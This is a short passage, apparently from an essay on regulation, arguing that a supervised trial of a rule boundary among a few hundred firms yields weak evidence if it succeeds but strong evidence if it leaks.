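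A good result from the trial would be weak evidence that the boundary works, because volunteers who know someone is watching will behave better than strangers, and small sums may not be worth the effort of evading the rules. A bad result would be much stronger evidence, because a boundary that leaks badly among a few hundred supervised firms is unlikely to do better once large sums are at stake.
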